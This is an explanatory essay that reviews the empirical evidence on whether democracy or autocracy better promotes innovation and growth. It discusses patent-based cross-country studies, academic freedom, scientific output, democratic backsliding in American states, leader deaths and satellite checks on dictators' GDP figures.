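People who think autocracy helps innovation usually mention China, Singapore or South Korea, and rarely Zaire or Burma. Income per person in Zaire more than halved under Mobutu Sese Seko between 1965 and 1997. Burma's military ruler, Ne Win, cancelled much of the country's currency in 1987 without compensating holders. Both men were as free to impose a plan as Park Chung-hee was in South Korea.

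Autocracies were bound to produce many of the successes because they were so common. In the data of Acemoglu and colleagues, only 31.5 per cent of countries were democracies in 1960. Even if the form of government made no difference to growth, about two-thirds of the countries that grew quickly from then on would have started as autocracies.

Growth rates also vary more among autocracies than among democracies, and since the 1960s autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest and the slowest growers. In a hypothetical example, autocracies grow by 2 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, while democracies grow by 2.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2. If there are equal numbers of each and growth rates follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of autocracies grow faster than 6 per cent a year, compared with 4 per cent of democracies.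 Autocracies then make up four out of five of these fast growers, although their average growth is lower. About 16 per cent of autocracies also shrink by more than 2 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent of democracies.

Democratic successes get less attention. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and for the next three decades it was one of the fastest-growing economies in the world, helped by its diamonds. To find out the usual effects of autocracy, researchers have to compare all the countries for which they have data.

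### Four tests of Popper's claim

Gao and colleagues compared changes in patenting in countries that became democratic with changes over the same years in countries that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of a country's permanent features, such as its geography. They found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their originality or how often later patents cited them. Wang and colleagues later reached the opposite conclusion. *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?* (Seo and Lee, 2024) also found a positive effect, while *Democracy's limited impact on innovation* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found no statistically significant effect.

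| Study | Countries and years | Measure of innovation | Effect of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156, from 1964 to 2010 | US patents, their citations and originality | None found |
| Wang and colleagues | 132, from 1980 to 2017 | Patent and trademark applications | Positive |
| Seo and Lee | 101, from 1997 to 2018 | US patents | Positive, but of very different sizes |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 61 developing countries, from 2013 to 2020 | An index of innovation output | None found |

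Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count patents. Wang and colleagues counted applications to national patent offices instead of US patents, and Seo and Lee object that this includes applications by foreigners. A German company that files in Brazil to protect its sales there adds to Brazil's total without inventing anything there. If democracies attract more foreign companies, they will look more inventive than they are. Counts of US patents are biased too, because companies in countries that sell a lot to the United States have more reason to apply there.

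Lasting differences between countries matter even more. Among countries with similar incomes, populations, trade and research spending, Seo and Lee found that democracies had about 47 per cent more US patents. When they compared each country with its own past, the advantage dropped to 6 per cent. The larger figure probably includes the effect of old universities and other strengths that democracies already had. The smaller one depends on countries that changed regime between 1997 and 2018. South Korea and Taiwan had become democracies before then, so their transitions don't affect it.

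The measure of democracy also affects the result. The 6 per cent comes from a measure that classes each country as either democratic or not. Seo and Lee also used Polity, which scores countries from −10 to 10. By that measure, a country that rises by ten points gets about 28 per cent more patents, even compared with its own past. The yes-or-no measure may show a smaller effect because it treats a slight change that makes a country count as democratic the same as the fall of a harsh dictatorship. Seo and Lee hold research spending constant, so they would miss any benefit that democracy brings by raising it.

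Time lags are a particular problem for Ahmed and colleagues, whose data cover only eight years. Someone who begins a doctorate in the year of a country's first free election may not receive a patent until a decade later. Ahmed and colleagues note that a transition to stable democracy usually takes more than twenty years. Few countries change much politically in eight years, so a study this short could easily miss a real effect. Seo and Lee describe earlier research on Latin America which found that long-lasting political systems, whether democratic or autocratic, had more patent applications, and that long-lasting democracies had the most.

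The four studies give little reason to expect a surge of patents soon after a dictatorship falls. They are less informative about the effects of fifty years of democracy, because countries that have been democratic for that long differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Free information and open markets

Popper thought democracy helps by protecting criticism, so its effect may be easier to see in measures of free expression than in measures of elections. Seo and Lee cite a 2006 study of 29 countries by Varsakelis, who found more patents per person where the press was freer and civil liberties were stronger. But the study covered only 1995 to 2000, too short a period to see what happened when a country's press became freer.

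Yoon and colleagues used data on 121 countries to compare two ways democracy could promote innovation, through free information and through pro-market institutions. The two do not always go together. Singapore, for example, has some of the world's most market-friendly institutions but also has censorship. They found that democracy promoted innovation mainly through free information. Their explanation is that inventors combine ideas from many sources, and censorship makes those ideas harder to find and discuss.

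This conclusion appears to conflict with the evidence from the Rhineland, where French rule brought legal equality and open trade but no free press, and patenting seems to have risen. The two findings can both be true, because the Rhineland was emerging from guilds and serfdom, while most countries today have abolished such barriers. But Yoon and colleagues can separate the two routes only if they have accounted for everything else that affects both censorship and innovation, which is difficult when comparing whole countries.

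*Democracy's Unique Advantage in Promoting Economic Growth* (Tang and Tang, 2018) argues that an autocrat can copy most of democracy's economic advantages, such as good schools and secure property, without much danger. But autocrats can't let people freely challenge existing ideas and institutions, because their own rule is one of those institutions. Tang and Tang therefore expect liberty to help growth only once a country is rich enough to need innovation rather than imitation. They report that data on 79 developing countries from 1970 to 2010 fit this prediction.

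However, Tang and Tang measured political stability and private investment rather than innovation, because most developing countries lacked a sound patent system until recently. Stability and investment can both rise for reasons unrelated to new technology. Tang and Tang also dispute earlier research that found democracy speeds up total factor productivity growth at every level of income. When they used productivity figures from the Penn World Table, a standard source, this general effect was no longer significant.

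### Academic freedom

In *Academic freedom and innovation* (2024), Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues studied scientists' freedom directly, using data on 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. Their index of academic freedom runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a survey of more than 2,000 experts, who judged, for example, whether scholars could choose their own research and whether campuses were free of political surveillance.

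A rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later and, among countries with the same number of applications, 29 per cent more forward citations five years later. One standard deviation is about a third of the whole scale. India's score fell by slightly more than that between 2011 and 2021, and the American score fell by about half as much.

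These two estimates come from an ordinary regression that allows for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. A country that becomes richer or more peaceful may gain both academic freedom and patents, so Audretsch and colleagues also used instrumental variables. With one of these, the country's level of liberal democracy five years earlier, the estimated effect rose to 61 per cent for patents and 216 per cent for citations.

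The instrument is valid only if past democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom, which is hard to believe. Democracy may also change courts, schools, trade and the freedom to start a company, and Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge evidence that it affects innovation directly. When they accounted for income, population and migration in a smaller sample, the estimate for patents fell from 61 to 25 per cent. The larger estimate probably included the effects of some of these other influences.

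The result also conflicts with that of Gao and colleagues, who found no effect of democracy on patents. The method behind the result measures how much patenting rises with past democracy and attributes the whole rise to academic freedom. If democracy had no effect on patents, patenting would not rise with past democracy.

Audretsch and colleagues also used a country's own academic freedom five years earlier as an instrument. This makes it less likely that a recent burst of innovation explains the freedom, but whatever made a country both free and inventive five years ago probably still affects it. All the instruments were strong in statistical tests, which means only that past freedom predicts present freedom very well.

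The timing of the relationship is another reason for caution. Academic freedom was almost as closely related to patents in the same year as to patents two or four years later. New research normally takes years to produce an invention, so a causal effect should grow with time. This test is not decisive, because a country with academic freedom this year usually had it in earlier years too.

The patent data have gaps as well. Where the database had no records, Audretsch and colleagues entered zero patents, even though some countries may have had unreported patents. The results remain positive after 1980, when the records are better, but the estimate for citations is about half as large.

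The relationship was much stronger in the 25 countries with the most patents, where a rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom went with 115 per cent more applications. Outside the top 75 it was slightly negative. We would expect this if academic freedom mattered most near the technological frontier. But countries that file very few patents can't show much change whatever happens in their universities, so the pattern may partly come from grouping countries by their number of patents.

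The study shows that academic freedom and innovation tend to rise together within countries. The German dismissals of 1933 are better evidence of cause and effect because they did not depend on how good the scientists were.

### Fewer fields of research

Patents miss much of what universities do. *Autocrats and the Academy*, a conference paper by Wig, Dahlum and Gjerløw, uses more than 20 million scientific publications from 1950 to 2020 and data on 13,000 universities. They argue that dictators want the economic benefits of science but fear that universities will help their opponents. They found that autocracy considerably reduced scientific output, most of all in the social sciences and humanities. The reduction was also larger where opposition to the regime was strong.

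*Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries*, a study presented by the economist Carlo Schwarz, covers universities, scientists and major discoveries around the world since 1900. According to its abstract, countries with better political institutions have larger academic sectors and produce more research, including more discoveries that win Nobel prizes. They also produce more frontier research than other countries with the same number of academics. The researchers examined what happened after institutions suddenly improved or declined, and concluded that the institutions themselves caused these differences. The abstract gives no figures for the size of the effects.

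The study also found that autocracies concentrate research in fewer fields and excel in some of them. The Soviet Union, which was strong in physics but banned genetics, is an obvious example. China fits this pattern less well, since it leads in highly cited papers across a wide range of technologies.

Concentrating on a few fields can be sensible if the government knows which ones will matter, but the most useful discoveries often come from unexpected fields. In the 1960s the American microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. An enzyme from one of them later made it practical to copy DNA quickly, a technique now used in laboratories everywhere. A planner looking for better medical tests would have had no reason to fund research on hot springs. The harm to social science may also matter for technology, because economists and sociologists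 are among those who can tell a government that its industrial policy is failing.

### American states where democracy weakened

Countries differ in so many ways that some researchers prefer to compare regions within a single country. *The economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues, 2025) compares American states between 2000 and 2023, using an index of 51 indicators of how democratic a state is, such as waiting times at polling stations and how fairly politicians draw electoral districts. Democracy declined substantially at some point in 33 states by the paper's broadest definition and in 18 by its narrowest.

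To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they identified common economic trends in states where democracy had not declined. They then measured how far the other states departed from those trends while their democracies were weakening. In states that had spent a typical total of seven years in democratic decline, companies spent 8 to 14 per cent less on research than expected, or 4 to 10 per cent less counting only the companies' own money. States where democracy weakened also received 3 to 4 per cent fewer patents than expected.

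All these states share a currency and a patent office, so the comparison avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. But the results for patents are fragile. In the main analysis, Boese-Schlosser and colleagues found no significant fall in patent applications. It would be odd for grants to fall if applications did not, because the national patent office decides which applications to grant. When the researchers made a separate allowance for the Covid years, the estimated fall in grants grew from 3 or 4 per cent to between 14 and 18 per cent, although the patent data include only one of those years.

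The cause is also uncertain. Democracy weakened more often in states where Republicans controlled both houses of the legislature, and those states may have changed their taxes or university funding at the same time. The statistical method can adjust for influences that also affect the other states, but not for a policy introduced only when democracy weakens. A company may also have moved its laboratory to another state, with no loss to the country as a whole. Even the states with the lowest scores hold elections that the governing party can lose, so these results can't be applied directly to a dictatorship.

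### Industries near and far from the frontier

A small average effect of democracy could hide large effects that cancel each other out. In *Democracy, Technology, and Growth* (2007), Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi looked for such effects by comparing industries. Political rights helped growth in industries close to the technological frontier, but made no difference or even did harm in industries far behind it.

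Suppose that democracy adds 1 percentage point a year to growth in advanced industries and subtracts half a point in backward ones. In a country where advanced industries make up a third of the economy, the two effects cancel out, and a researcher looking at the whole economy would conclude that democracy has no effect on growth. If advanced industries made up two-thirds, democracy would add half a point.

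Aghion and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily new firms can enter a market. Democracies tend to have much lower barriers to entry, because voters can punish politicians who protect established companies. The finding is some of the best support for the theory that autocracy becomes a greater handicap as a country approaches the technological frontier. But it also suggests that an autocracy could avoid much of the damage by letting new firms in, as China did in electric cars.

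Acemoglu and colleagues found no such difference between rich and poor countries when they studied 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it between 1960 and 2010. Besides the method based on regional waves of democratisation, they used two others, which put the gain in income per person at 20 to 25 per cent after 25 years. A gain of 20 per cent amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The gain was larger where more people had been to secondary school.

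The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to more investment and to better schooling and health, all of which can help a poor country grow even if it invents nothing. Their study is strong evidence that democracy does not generally hold back growth, but only indirect evidence that it helps innovation.

### When an autocrat dies

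If Sah is right that concentrated power makes results more volatile, replacing the ruler should matter more in an autocracy than in a democracy. Ordinary changes of ruler are a poor test because people often remove a leader when the economy is doing badly. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken instead studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents after the Second World War, because the timing of such deaths rarely has anything to do with recent economic growth.

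"Do Leaders Matter?" compares economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders in office. In autocracies, growth changed by more than chance could explain, rising in some countries and falling in others. China after Mao is the best-known improvement. In democracies, the paper finds no clear effect. The changes were largest where the leader had faced few constraints, as Sah's theory predicts. But 57 deaths is a small sample once divided by type of government. A new ruler can also change growth by ending a war or controlling inflation, without any effect on technology.

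In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (2025), Emanuele Millemaci, Fabio Monteforte and Jonathan Temple found little sign that autocrats in general had planned for the long term. Supporters of autocracy may reply that a ruler who expects to stay in office for decades at least has time to plan, but such a ruler may still spend the money on palaces or the secret police.

### Growth that satellites cannot see

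Many of these comparisons rely on governments' own economic figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared such figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Growing economies usually become brighter because people build more roads, shops and factories. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did.

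Martínez estimates that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by as much as 35 per cent. At that upper limit, a reported rate of 5 per cent would mean actual growth of about 3.7 per cent. The gap between reported growth and growth in night-time light remained when he accounted for differences in wealth and kinds of industry, which could affect how much light a country uses for each unit of output. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate.

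Such exaggeration inflates estimates of total factor productivity and makes democracy look less beneficial than it is. When a country becomes democratic and stops exaggerating, its growth will seem to slow, while its autocratic neighbours continue to report growth that did not happen.

American patents and export sales are much harder for a government to inflate. Exaggeration therefore can't explain the rise of South Korea or Singapore, but it may be why some less deserving dictatorships have been counted as economic miracles.
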